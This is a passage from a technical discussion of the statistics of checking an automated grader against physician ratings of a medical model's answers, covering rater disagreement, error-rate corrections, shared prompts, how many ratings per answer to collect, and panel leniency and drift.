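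The right-hand columns of the table are probably too pessimistic for a policy whose answers are nearly all clearly good. They keep d at 22.5%, but HealthBench physicians disagreed in only 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%. These columns fit better when most answers are acceptable but many are borderline.

### Average verdicts and numerical scores

The discussion so far has assumed that each answer has one right verdict. If the gold judgment is instead the average verdict of a population of physicians, disagreement among them does not shrink the measured differences in pass rate, because a randomly chosen physician's verdict, though always 0 or 1, equals the population average in expectation. The observed pass rate therefore needs no correction, and 400 verdicts per checkpoint can detect a 9.9-point change in the average verdict when pass rates are near 50%.

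Disagreement still raises the minimum detectable gap, because those verdicts are noisier than the averages behind them. If the company knew the average verdict on every answer, the minimum at d = 22.5% would be 7.3 points. The ratio of 9.9 to 7.3 is the same as the ratio of 13.4 to 9.9, so disagreement multiplies the number of ratings needed by 1.82 in both approaches, although they measure the change in different units.

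The same reasoning works for scores on a scale. Let B be the variance of the answers' average scores and W the average variance of different physicians' scores for one answer. With n answers and k independent ratings of each,

variance of the overall average = B/n + W/(nk)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives this formula for a model that answers each question several times, but the algebra is the same when several physicians rate each answer. Adding answers reduces both terms, while adding ratings per answer reduces only the second, so the best k depends on the cost of an answer and the cost of a rating.

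Suppose physicians score answers from 0 to 10, the answers' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, and physicians' scores for the same answer have a standard deviation of 2, so B is 2.25 and W is 4. With 400 answers per checkpoint and one rating each, the smallest detectable change is 0.50 points. Without physician noise, it would be 0.30.

For HealthBench's pass/fail verdicts, B is about 0.068 and W is about 0.1125. With 400 outputs from each of two checkpoints, each rated once, the smallest detectable change in the average verdict is 8.4 percentage points. It would be 5.2 points if W were zero. W is an average over easy and hard answers, so this calculation allows for some answers being harder to judge than others. It assumes that a new physician is chosen independently for each rating.

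### What the same prompts can and cannot gain

The company can reduce the smallest gap it can detect by giving both checkpoints the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for any version of the model, and comparing the two answers to each prompt removes the effect of that shared difficulty. If the two pass rates are about equal and the two verdicts on each prompt have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is multiplied by 1 − ρ.

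Only prompts on which the verdict changes say anything about which checkpoint is better. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* therefore calculates the minimum from the share of such prompts. Its formula amounts to

minimum detectable difference = 2.80 × √(share of prompts with different verdicts / n)

In 40 comparisons of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that shared prompts reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.53. *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026) estimated that using the same 80 test items for every model reduced the smallest detectable difference by 41%. In that data, the items accounted for 74.5% of the variance in scores.

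Leaderboard questions usually have fixed answers, though, and physicians' errors weaken the benefit. Two checkpoints may find the same question hard, but two independent physicians don't make the same mistakes about the answers. The correlation between observed verdicts is κρ, so a true correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.275 when half the outputs are acceptable and d is 22.5%. With 400 prompts, the minimum detectable gap then changes as follows:

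| | Different prompts | Same prompts (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect verdicts | 9.9 points | 7.0 points |
| d = 22.5% | 13.4 points | 11.4 points |

Even if the true verdict stayed the same on nearly every prompt, physicians' verdicts would still appear to change on 22.5% of prompts. That alone keeps the smallest detectable gap at about 9.0 points. Having one physician rate both answers may help, because the physician's guess about something the patient left out would then affect both verdicts.

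It is easy to miscalculate how many prompts a study needs when both models answer the same ones. In Kotawala's example, two models have pass rates of 65% and 60% with a correlation (ρ) of 0.30, and the study needs 1,028 prompts. Three of five common formulas and calculators lead to 515 if the user multiplies the figure for one group by 1 − ρ, which leaves out the second model's variance. With 515 prompts, the study would detect the 5-point difference only about half the time.

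### Correcting for unequal error rates

Physicians may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. For example, they may pass a fluent answer with a dangerous omission more often than they fail a sound one. Epidemiologists have the same problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of the share of people who have a disease, and gave a correction.

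For medical answers, let the *sensitivity* a be the share of acceptable answers that physicians pass, and the *specificity* b the share of unacceptable answers that they fail. Then

observed pass rate = aT + (1 − b)(1 − T)

Solving for T gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

T = (observed pass rate + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

The denominator, known as Youden's J, replaces the earlier factor of 1 − 2e. Suppose physicians pass 90% of acceptable answers and fail 80% of unacceptable ones, so that J = 0.7. A true pass rate of 64% then gives an observed rate of 64.8%, because the two kinds of error almost cancel. If the true rate fell to 44%, the observed rate would be 50.8%, so the 20-point fall would look like 14 points. An uncorrected pass rate that is about right at one checkpoint can therefore be misleading at the next.

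The correction removes the bias only if a and b are right, and it widens the interval even then. With 400 outputs and an observed pass rate of 64.8%, the standard error is 2.4 points before the correction. Dividing by J raises it to 3.4 points if the company knows a and b exactly. If the company has to estimate a and b from 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers, the standard error is 4.8 points, which makes the 95% interval about twice as wide as it was without the correction.

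*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which the corrected estimate is very uncertain. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The corrected estimate is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the test's specificity, which was estimated from only 32 women without HIV in a separate validation study.

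The correction can also return impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to recommendations of films that might not be in the catalog. It estimated specificity from only three confirmed out-of-catalog examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23, and no correction can recover defects from an observed rate of zero.

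Better intervals describe the remaining uncertainty more accurately but do not remove it. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that Rogan and Gladen's original interval performs poorly because it relies on a normal approximation. The adjusted interval in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contained the true value about 95% of the time in simulations. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers, the adjusted intervals for a model's win rate were still 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average.

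#### When the error rates change

Measuring drift seems to need less validation if the physicians' error rates are the same at both checkpoints, because the company can then divide the change in the observed pass rate by J and reuse one estimate of J throughout training. But training may change those error rates by changing the answers. Suppose the true pass rate stays at 64% while bad answers become more plausible, so that specificity falls from 80% to 70%. The observed pass rate rises from 64.8% to 68.4%. Correcting with the old error rates turns this rise into a false improvement of 5.1 points, which would hide an equal amount of drift.

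In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found a much worse case with language models as judges. On biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on that judge's raw verdicts, and 33.0 points behind (interval 19.4 to 49.3) after correction with error rates shared by both models. Correction with separate error rates for each model gave an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 points ahead.

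A different method, PPI++, at least identified the better model. This version of prediction-powered inference starts from the known answers on a small sample and adjusts the average using the judge's verdicts on the remaining outputs, giving them less weight when the judge is unreliable. Fiedler's estimate with this method was 14.9 points in Gemma's favor, but the interval, from 5.9 to 23.7, still excluded the true difference. The judges were unusually bad, so physicians would probably not cause errors this large, but the test shows why the company would need new validation ratings at later checkpoints.

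#### Correcting the grader instead

A company could try to avoid most physician ratings by correcting the automated grader's verdicts, which are nearly free. Lee and colleagues compare this with estimating the pass rate directly from the same human ratings. If the grader is equally accurate on good and bad answers, the correction can give a smaller variance only when that accuracy is above about 85%, and even then not for every pass rate. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for the correction to reduce the variance, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison.

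They also assume that human raters agree or have already settled their disagreements. If disagreements remain, the method can fail even with a perfect grader. Suppose the company estimates the grader's error rates by comparing it with single physicians at a checkpoint where half the answers are acceptable. Because physicians are wrong 12.9% of the time, the perfect grader appears to have a sensitivity and specificity of 87.1%. If 90% of answers are acceptable at a later checkpoint, the grader correctly passes 90%, but the Rogan–Gladen formula adjusts this to a pass rate of 104%.

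When the physicians' verdicts contain errors, the grader's apparent sensitivity depends on the pass rate. In this example, the apparent sensitivity would be 98% at the later checkpoint, although neither the grader nor the physicians had changed. Lee and colleagues show that their method remains valid when the true pass rate changes, but that result requires error-free reference labels.

### The ceiling on measured agreement

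A perfect proxy disagrees with a rater whenever the rater is wrong, so it agrees with a single rater at a rate of 1 − e, which is 87.1% for the physicians in that example. Two physicians agree less often, 1 − d = 77.5% of the time, because either can be wrong.

A proxy can therefore agree with raters more than they agree with one another. GPT-4.1 did so slightly with HealthBench physicians, but that doesn't mean it judges better than a physician. If a grader agrees with single physicians 80% of the time and its errors are independent of theirs, it is wrong on about 9.5% of answers.

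The agreement rate also does not determine the size of the gap. A grader that is wrong on 9.5% of items could overrate the policy by 9.5 points if all its errors favor the policy, or have no gap if they cancel out. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled and shifted the estimated rate by only 4 points.

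The ceiling of 87.1% assumes that physicians are equally likely to be wrong about every answer. If they aren't, the same disagreement rate of 22.5% is consistent with any ceiling between 77.5% and 87.1%. The best possible proxy gives the verdict that most physicians would give on each answer, so its agreement with a random physician is the average size of that majority. If physicians split evenly on 45% of answers and agree completely on the rest, the disagreement rate is still 22.5%, but the ceiling is 77.5%.

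More ratings of each answer would narrow this range, but a few are not enough. If 80% of physicians would accept an answer, three physicians will be unanimous 52% of the time and split two to one otherwise. The majority's share of the votes will average 84%, so counting votes overestimates the ceiling.

In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) studied this problem in GoEmotions, a dataset in which an average of 3.4 people labeled the emotion in each text. With seven emotion categories, Inoshita estimated the lowest possible error rate for any classifier at 25.8% by counting votes and 39.1% with a method that corrects for small samples. The same classifier could therefore seem to have room to improve or to be almost at its limit, depending on the estimate. Across all the estimates, the share of its errors that no model could avoid ranged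 from 38% to an impossible 103%.

Inoshita also tried to separate annotators' mistakes from real ambiguity, because treating every disagreement as ambiguity makes a classifier look closer to its limit. The only conclusion that held in all his checks was that at least about a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable. Emotion labels are more subjective than many medical judgments, so the percentages don't carry over to medicine. But HealthBench has even fewer ratings per case, usually two, so a company that uses such data to declare its grader "as good as a physician" should expect the same difficulty.

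### Where independent and uniform errors fail

Physicians make more errors on borderline answers than on clear ones, so no single e describes all answers. This matters little for a single pass rate if the target is the average verdict, because W already averages over easy and hard answers. It matters more for measuring drift if the target is a single right verdict. If training makes many answers more borderline, the shrinkage factor changes between checkpoints, and the observed pass rate can change even if the share of acceptable answers doesn't.

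Verdicts may also come in groups. Suppose the company's 400 verdicts come from applying four criteria to each of 100 answers, and verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3. The variance is 1.9 times as large as it would be with independent verdicts, and the minimum detectable gap rises from 13.4 to 18.4 points.

Correlation between questions adds uncertainty to real benchmark results. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages, and Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the top ten models form nine pairs with adjacent ranks. Kotawala found that allowing for correlation within subjects raised the number of these pairs that the benchmark could not separate from four to six.

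Answers read by the same physician also form a group, since they share that physician's leniency. Errors that physicians share are harder to notice. If all of them learned the same outdated guideline, they will pass the same wrong answers. Because they agree, d will be low and the formulas above will give an estimate of e near zero.

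## Is it better to rate more outputs or to rate each output more often?

If the company can pay for 1,000 ratings, physicians could rate 1,000 answers once each or 200 answers five times each. Five physicians give a more reliable verdict on any one answer than a single physician. But the company wants to know about all the answers its model might write, and 1,000 answers represent those better than 200.

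Most of the evidence favors rating more outputs for estimating an average or finding out which of two systems is better. Several simulation studies favor more ratings per output, mainly because they measure something else.

### The case for single ratings

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024, revised April 2026) study how to allocate a limited number of noisy labels when comparing two classifiers, which are programs that sort items into classes. An automated grader that passes or fails medical answers is a classifier, so their result applies directly to a company choosing between its current grader and a retrained one.

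Dorner and Hardt model the choice between two classifiers on a fixed labeling budget. Every item has one correct label, and each rater gives that label with a probability q above one half. An evaluator has m raters label each of n items, takes the majority vote as the item's label, and picks the classifier that matches more of these labels. The budget fixes the total number of ratings, mn. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for a large enough budget, the chance of picking the better classifier is highest with one rater per item (m = 1).

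Taking a majority vote makes the labels more accurate, but it helps less than using the same ratings to cover more items. Each item scores +1 if only the better classifier matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if the two classifiers agree. If the better classifier is more accurate by ε and a single rater is right with probability q, the average score is (2q − 1)ε, which is the true difference multiplied by the same shrinkage factor as before. A majority of three raters is right with probability 3q² − 2q³, which raises the average score by a factor of 1 + 2q(1 − q), or at most 1.5. Spending the same budget on three times as many items, each rated once, reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, which is a larger improvement at every level of rater accuracy.

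The same trade-off applies to comparing two checkpoints. At a disagreement rate of 22.5%, taking the majority vote of three ratings multiplies the observed difference by only 1.225. With 400 ratings per checkpoint and pass rates near one half, the minimum detectable gap is 13.4 points if physicians rate 400 answers once each, but 18.9 points if they rate 133 answers three times each.

Dorner and Hardt first argue this using Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound on the chance of picking the worse classifier. That does not prove that single labels are better, because the bound might be looser for majority votes. They therefore use Cramér's theorem, which gives the exact rate at which the chance of a mistake shrinks in large samples. If an item scores +1, −1 and 0 with probabilities x, y and z, the chance of a mistake with n items falls roughly as (2√(xy) + z)ⁿ. They start the proof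 at q = ½, where labels are coin flips and a majority of several is no more informative than one. They then show that, when errors are independent, the advantage of single labels only grows as raters become more accurate.

Cramér's theorem also gives much smaller sample sizes than Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the two classifiers are 75% and 85% accurate and raters are right 75% of the time. To guarantee a 95% chance of picking the better classifier with one label per item, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2,400 labels and Cramér's theorem about 770. With three labels per item, Cramér's theorem requires about 1,220 labels in total. Under the same conditions, Dorner and Hardt can guarantee that the best of 17 models will come first with 1,500 labels, which is too few for Hoeffding's inequality to give a guarantee for even two models.

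The theorem covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt also calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, many with small samples. As long as their assumptions held, rounding errors could explain any exceptions they found.

The most important assumption is that raters are at least as accurate on items where only the better classifier is right as on items where only the worse one is right. A second assumption rules out a similar imbalance in how much a majority vote improves the labels. The first assumption could easily fail if a company's old grader passes fluent answers that omit a warning and many physicians pass them too. Suppose the new grader alone is right on 15% of answers and the old grader alone on 10%, but physicians are right on only 70% of the first group and 90% of the second. Single ratings would then put the new grader 2 points behind,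 although it is 5 points ahead, and rating more answers would make the company more confident in the wrong grader. A majority of five physicians would put the new grader ahead by 0.3 points. Still, when Dorner and Hardt tried settings that broke the first assumption, single labels did better in two thirds of them.

Ratings from professional translators also favor rating more outputs over rating each output more often. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations from English into German and Chinese. Three professional translators marked the errors in every translation of 181 documents. The team then simulated many smaller studies by sampling these ratings and checked how often a second study confirmed the direction of every significant difference in the first. Studies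 with one rating for each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings for each of n/2 documents.

One reason is that raters can disagree about individual documents and still agree about the systems overall. Riley and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of raters with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the Chinese data, tau averaged 0.29 when rankings were based on a single document and 0.85 when they were based on all the documents both raters had read.

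They also found that having the same translator judge every system's version of a document roughly doubled stability in the German data, compared with assigning translations freely.

These findings come from translators who knew the task well. The data included only three ratings per translation, so they cannot show the effect of collecting ten. Riley and colleagues also warn that a stable ranking can still be wrong.

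### Simulations that favor more ratings

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found nearly the opposite. For a fixed total number of ratings, collecting as many as 100 per item could give more reliable results than collecting fewer. They fitted statistical distributions to real ratings of toxic and offensive posts and used them to simulate a group of raters and two models. One model draws its responses from the same distribution as the raters, and the other from a slightly distorted version, so a good test should find the first model better. They compared the models by mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's mean response to an item and the raters' mean. On this metric, with 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters per item to find the first model better. That is 25,000 ratings, far more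 than most test sets contain.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, then extended the method to categorical ratings. It tested totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item. Of the measures it compared, two show the contrast most clearly. Accuracy is based on whether the model's most common response to an item matches the raters'. Total variation compares the full distributions of responses, so it also reflects whether 60% or 90% of raters called a comment toxic.

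| Ratings simulated | Accuracy: smallest sufficient total | Best number per item | Total variation: smallest sufficient total | Best number per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
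| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend rating more items to measure agreement with the majority and using more raters per item to measure the range of opinion. They say the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

The totals are much smaller than the 25,000 ratings in the earlier study, probably in large part because the simulated models differed more. In the table, the worse model's response probabilities are 30% random noise, whereas Homan and colleagues show results for distortions of 0.05 and 0.1. These numbers are on different scales, but even a moderate change in the size of a difference greatly changes the sample needed to detect it. The earlier study also simulated numerical ratings rather than categories. A claim that 1,000 ratings are enough is therefore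 of little use unless it specifies the size of the difference to be detected.

The advice to use more than ten ratings per item also depends on how one defines reliability. The table gives the number of ratings per item with the lowest p-value. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead, the best number for total variation was between one and eight on all five sets of ratings. In another simulation, with 2,500 ratings in total, the better model came out ahead by total variation in 86% of runs with one rating per item, 77% with ten and 87% with 250. By accuracy, it came out ahead in 86% of runs with one rating but only 23% with 250, presumably because that left only ten items, so the two models often tied.

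Both studies treat every rating as independent, although most raters judge many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) resampled real ratings while keeping track of who had rated what. For toxic comments, which the same raters had judged in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of eight measures, including accuracy. The study also weakens the rule that accuracy favors more items, because one rating per item was best for accuracy on toxic comments, but 40 and 100 were best on the other two datasets.

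### An average needs fewer ratings per output than a distribution

The two groups of studies mostly estimate different things. The company can estimate the average share of physicians who would accept an answer by averaging single verdicts over many answers, because overly favorable and overly harsh verdicts cancel out. Distances are never negative, so they do not cancel out when averaged.

Suppose 70% of physicians would accept each answer, and a grader correctly predicts that share. If only one physician rates each answer, the observed share is either 100% or 0%, so the grader's correct predictions miss it by an average of 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 70 = 42 points. Rating more answers does not reduce this average, but collecting more ratings per answer reduces it to about 11 points with ten ratings and 4 points with a hundred.

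With only one rating per answer, the wrong grader can even appear better than the correct one. A second grader that predicts 100% acceptance for every answer would have an average distance of only 30 points, which is less than the correct grader's. With three ratings per answer, the correct grader's average distance falls to 21 points, while the second grader's stays at 30. The simulations do not test for this kind of reversal because their worse model was only a noisier copy of the better one.

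Even when the distribution is the target, one rating per answer can be enough if the company squares the distances. The correct grader then scores 0.21 and the overconfident one 0.30, so the correct grader ranks higher because a lower score is better. The expected squared distance equals the grader's true squared error plus the variance of a single verdict, and that variance is the same for both graders.

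*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also favors spreading ratings out, although it aims to predict how a panel will vote. In three collections of emotion labels, a second additional vote on the same item improved predictions by only about a third as much as the first. Spreading a fixed budget across more items beat concentrating it on fewer in all 15 comparisons, and the advantage was significant in 14.

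The proxy–gold gap is a difference between averages, so the company should generally collect one rating per answer. Dorner and Hardt make an exception when each answer has one right verdict and the company wants to know the exact size of the gap, because the errors of single raters distort the estimate however many answers they rate. If 90% of answers are acceptable and physicians are wrong 12.9% of the time, single ratings give a pass rate of 79.7%, while majority votes of three physicians give 86.3%. The company can correct the single ratings instead of paying for three ratings of every answer, but only if it knows how often physicians disagree.

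### The best number of ratings per output

With k ratings of each of n answers, the variance of the overall average is again B/n + W/(nk), where B reflects differences between answers and W disagreement about the same answer. Let c be the cost of obtaining one answer to rate and r the cost of one rating. The total cost is then n(c + kr), and multiplying the variance by the cost gives

(B + W/k)(c + kr) = Bc + Wr + Bkr + Wc/k

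The number of answers cancels out, so the best k is the one that makes this product smallest. Only the last two terms depend on k. Setting the derivative to zero gives Br = Wc/k², or

k = √[(W/B) × (c/r)]

More ratings per answer are therefore worth collecting when physicians disagree a lot compared with how much the answers differ, or when answers are expensive compared with ratings. Since k must be a whole number, a second rating is worthwhile only if c/r is greater than 2B/W.

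For HealthBench, B is about 0.068 and W about 0.1125, so a second rating per answer is worthwhile if an answer costs more than 1.2 times as much as a rating, and a third if it costs more than 3.6 times as much. Language models write answers for almost nothing, and *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) treats the cost of producing outputs as negligible compared with human evaluation. If an answer costs one cent and a physician's rating costs $10, the formula gives k = 0.04, so the best choice is the minimum of one rating per answer.

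The cost of a rating includes the time spent reading the conversation, because every rater has to read it. Suppose a physician paid $120 an hour spends four minutes reading a conversation and one minute judging it. Each rating then costs $10. If the company mistakenly counted the $8 of reading time as a cost of the answer and only the remaining $2 as the cost of the rating, the formula would give k = 2.6, and three ratings would seem best.

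Some answers are expensive to obtain. If a specialist spends half an hour writing a new case and its grading criteria, each answer costs $60 before anyone rates it, and the formula gives k = 3.2, so the company should have three physicians rate each answer. If it uses the same cases at ten checkpoints, the cost per answer falls to $6 and one rating is again enough.

The ratio of W to B also varies between tasks. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), people rated emojis that language models had chosen to represent sentences. Differences between sentences accounted for only 7.3% of the random variation, while differences between annotators, their reactions to particular sentences and leftover noise together accounted for 84.6%. That makes the ratio about 12, so a second rating of each output would be worthwhile even if an output cost only about a sixth as much as a rating. But the formula does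 not determine how many different people should supply the ratings, and removing any one of this study's three annotators could change which model came first.

A company with a cheap grader could also have physicians rate only some of the answers and use the grader's scores for the rest, with a correction based on the answers that both have rated. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) shows that when the grader is almost free, this saves money only if the grader's mean squared difference from the physicians' verdicts is smaller than the variance of those verdicts. For pass/fail verdicts, the mean squared difference is the rate at which the grader disagrees with a physician. HealthBench verdicts have a variance of about 0.18, so the grader would have to agree with physicians on more than 82% of answers. Physicians agree with one another on only about 78%, so a grader that merely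 matched a typical physician would not save the company any money.

### Why some outputs need a second rating

Rating each answer once does not show how much physicians disagree. Suppose 1,000 answers each get one physician's rating, and 77% of them pass. This could happen if all physicians would pass the same 770 answers, or if 77% of physicians would pass any given answer.

The company can still calculate the standard error of the average verdict from single ratings, because their variation already includes the effect of disagreement. But it needs the disagreement rate to correct for shrinkage, to calculate the best number of ratings per answer, and to know how closely a perfect grader could match a single physician. Dorner and Hardt recommend collecting several labels for a small initial sample before switching to single labels. The company should choose the answers that get a second rating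 at random and keep the second physician from seeing the first verdict. If it sent only difficult answers to a second physician, it would overestimate the disagreement rate.

Suppose the company splits its 1,000 ratings evenly between two checkpoints. The table uses the HealthBench variances, with the average verdict of physicians as the target.

| Ratings per answer | Answers per checkpoint | Smallest detectable change in the average verdict |
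|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 7.5 points |
| 1 for 300 answers, 2 for 100 | 400 | 8.1 points |
| 2 | 250 | 8.8 points |
| 3 | 167 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 100 | 11.9 points |
| 10 | 50 | 15.8 points |

The mixed design in the second row is a sensible choice. It raises the smallest detectable change by only 0.6 points compared with single ratings, and it gives the company 200 pairs of verdicts for estimating disagreement. The smallest detectable change will probably be below 8.1 points if both checkpoints answer the same 400 questions and the same physician rates both answers to each question without knowing which checkpoint wrote which.

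If the company is choosing among more than two checkpoints, it can also save ratings by giving fewer to those that are clearly worse. Zouhar and colleagues show that, when errors in the top ranks matter most and all models' scores vary equally, the best plan under their weighting is to make each model's number of ratings proportional to one divided by its current rank. With four checkpoints, the leader would get 48% of the ratings and the others 24%, 16% and 12%.

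Two hundred pairs give only a rough estimate of disagreement. If physicians split on 22.5% of them, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 28%. If each answer has one right verdict, an observed 7.4-point fall in the pass rate could then reflect a true fall of 9 to 11 points, before accounting for sampling error in the pass rates.

The pairs are even less useful for measuring whether disagreement changed during training. If the disagreement rate rose from 22.5% at the first checkpoint to 30% at the second, 100 pairs from each would detect the change less than one time in four. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 540 pairs per checkpoint, more than twice the company's whole budget.

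## Which rater errors remain however many outputs are rated?

The formulas so far assume a new, randomly chosen physician for every rating. Companies that run spot checks usually rely on the same few people, so part of the error doesn't shrink as those people rate more outputs. The *residual floor* is the smallest gap that a panel could detect even if it rated unlimited outputs.

### Leniency in a small panel

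Suppose R physicians divide n answers among themselves, so that each answer gets one rating. If L is the variance of physicians' leniency and V is the remaining variance of a single verdict, then

variance of the pass rate = L/R + V/n

Rating more answers shrinks only the second term. Borgohain and Mariathas estimated L at 0.0043 in the HealthBench data, so with four physicians, the standard error cannot fall below √(0.0043/4) = 0.033, or 3.3 points, however many answers they rate.

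The error enters twice when a different panel judges each checkpoint. The table uses the HealthBench variances, with physicians' average verdict as the target.

| Physicians per panel | Standard error from leniency | Smallest detectable change, 400 answers per checkpoint | Residual floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 points | 27.3 points | 26.0 points |
| 2 | 4.6 points | 20.2 points | 18.4 points |
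| 4 | 3.3 points | 15.4 points | 13.0 points |
| 10 | 2.1 points | 11.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 40 | 1.0 points | 9.3 points | 4.1 points |

If a different physician rated each answer, the same 400 answers would be enough to detect a change of 8.4 points. Four physicians could not detect a change that small even if they rated a million answers.

Leniency also causes false alarms. A company that treats the 400 verdicts from its four physicians as independent will calculate a standard error of 2.1 points per checkpoint, but the real one is 3.9. If nothing has changed between the checkpoints, the company will then wrongly find a change about 28% of the time when it tests at the 5% level.

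L could be somewhat different for another company. When Borgohain and Mariathas added the theme of each conversation to their model, the physicians' share of the variance fell from 2.4% to 1.8%, which would lower the 3.3 points to about 2.8. The number of criteria probably matters more. About 8% of the variance in HealthBench seems to come from physicians reading the same criterion differently, and this partly averages out over 34 criteria. If a company asks a single question about every answer, such as whether it is safe to send, each physician's reading of that question shifts all their verdicts in the same direction, just as leniency does. With four physicians, the standard error would then be about 6.8 points.

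In a 2026 study of multi-level annotator modeling, Pandita and colleagues measured how much ignoring such effects understates the number of ratings needed. They resampled whole raters, along with everything each had rated, using data on toxic comments and on 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety. The test was to identify the better of two simulated models, one of which had 20% of its responses replaced at random. When the models were compared by accuracy, 25,000 ratings were enough if the analysis ignored who gave each rating, but 50,000 were too few if it took this into account. Accounting for raters also increased the number needed from 5,000 to 50,000 for F1 score and from 1,000 to 2,500 for mean absolute error.

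These multiples don't apply directly to a spot check. The simulated models draw their responses from the same pool of raters, so, unlike a real model, they inherit the raters' strictness.

Pandita and colleagues note that most evaluations have only three to five raters per item. They repeated their analysis with five of the 123 raters but did not calculate how much variance such a small panel misses. Resampling from a panel of R raters reproduces, on average, a fraction (R − 1)/R of the variance between raters, so it misses a third with three raters and a fifth with five. Which raters happen to be on the panel matters more than this average shortfall. If the true standard deviation of leniency is 6.6 points, 95% of five-physician panels would give an estimate between 2 and 11 points, even if each physician read unlimited answers. With three physicians, the range would be 1 to 13. A company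 therefore can't reliably estimate its residual floor from a small panel.

### What cancels when the same raters judge both checkpoints

The company can remove most of the leniency error from its estimate of drift by having the same physicians judge both checkpoints. A physician whose pass rate is 6.6 points lower than colleagues' will be that much stricter at both, so subtracting one checkpoint's pass rate from the other's removes the difference. The physicians should read the two sets of answers in one shuffled batch without labels. If they read the sets months apart, their strictness may have changed in between, and if they know which answers are newer, they may expect them to be better.

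The panel's leniency cancels only in measurements of drift. The gap at a single checkpoint still contains all of it, and with four physicians the residual floor for that gap is 9.2 points. With independent raters, a gap at one checkpoint is easier to measure than drift, but with a small fixed panel it can be harder.

Leniency also doesn't fully cancel out if the answers have become clearer or more borderline. Strict and generous physicians agree on obviously good answers, so their ratings differ less as such answers become more common.

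A physician's liking for one checkpoint's style does not cancel at all. For physician r,

change in pass rate = change in gold judgment + change in r's personal liking + sampling error

Suppose training makes the answers longer and adds bullet points, which some physicians find clearer and others find tiresome. If the resulting change in pass rate varies between physicians with a standard deviation of 5 points, then with four physicians the standard error is 2.5 points and the residual floor is 7.0. Hiding the labels doesn't help, because the physicians are reacting to the text itself. More physicians would reduce this error, as long as their tastes differ.

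### Changes in raters' standards

Physicians' standards can also change over the months of a training project. They may become stricter once they have seen what a good model can do, or more lenient after reading hundreds of similar answers. In the medical company example, the true drift is 11 points. If the physicians became 5 points stricter between the two spot checks, they would pass 60% of the later answers instead of 65%, and the company would measure a drift of 16 points. If they became 5 points more lenient, the company would measure a drift of only 6.

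To detect such a change, the company can keep a fixed set of old answers and slip some of them, unlabelled, into each new batch. The old answers have not changed, so a lasting change in their pass rate must come from the raters. If the company re-rates the whole earlier sample, it can subtract this change from the measured change in gold judgment:

(new answers now − old answers then) − (old answers now − old answers then) = new answers now − old answers now

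The company then compares two sets of answers that physicians rated at the same time, and uses the earlier ratings only to check whether rating standards have changed.

A small fixed set of answers can reveal only a large shift. If different physicians rate 200 old answers on each occasion, the smallest detectable shift at HealthBench's level of disagreement is 9.4 points. With 1,000 answers, it is 4.2 points. Returning the answers to the physicians who first rated them is more efficient, because each physician's leniency and lasting opinions then cancel out. If occasion noise makes up 20% to 40% of the HealthBench residual, as Borgohain and Mariathas suggest, 200 answers could reveal a shift as small as about 5 to 7 points. However, physicians may remember the answers and repeat their earlier ratings.

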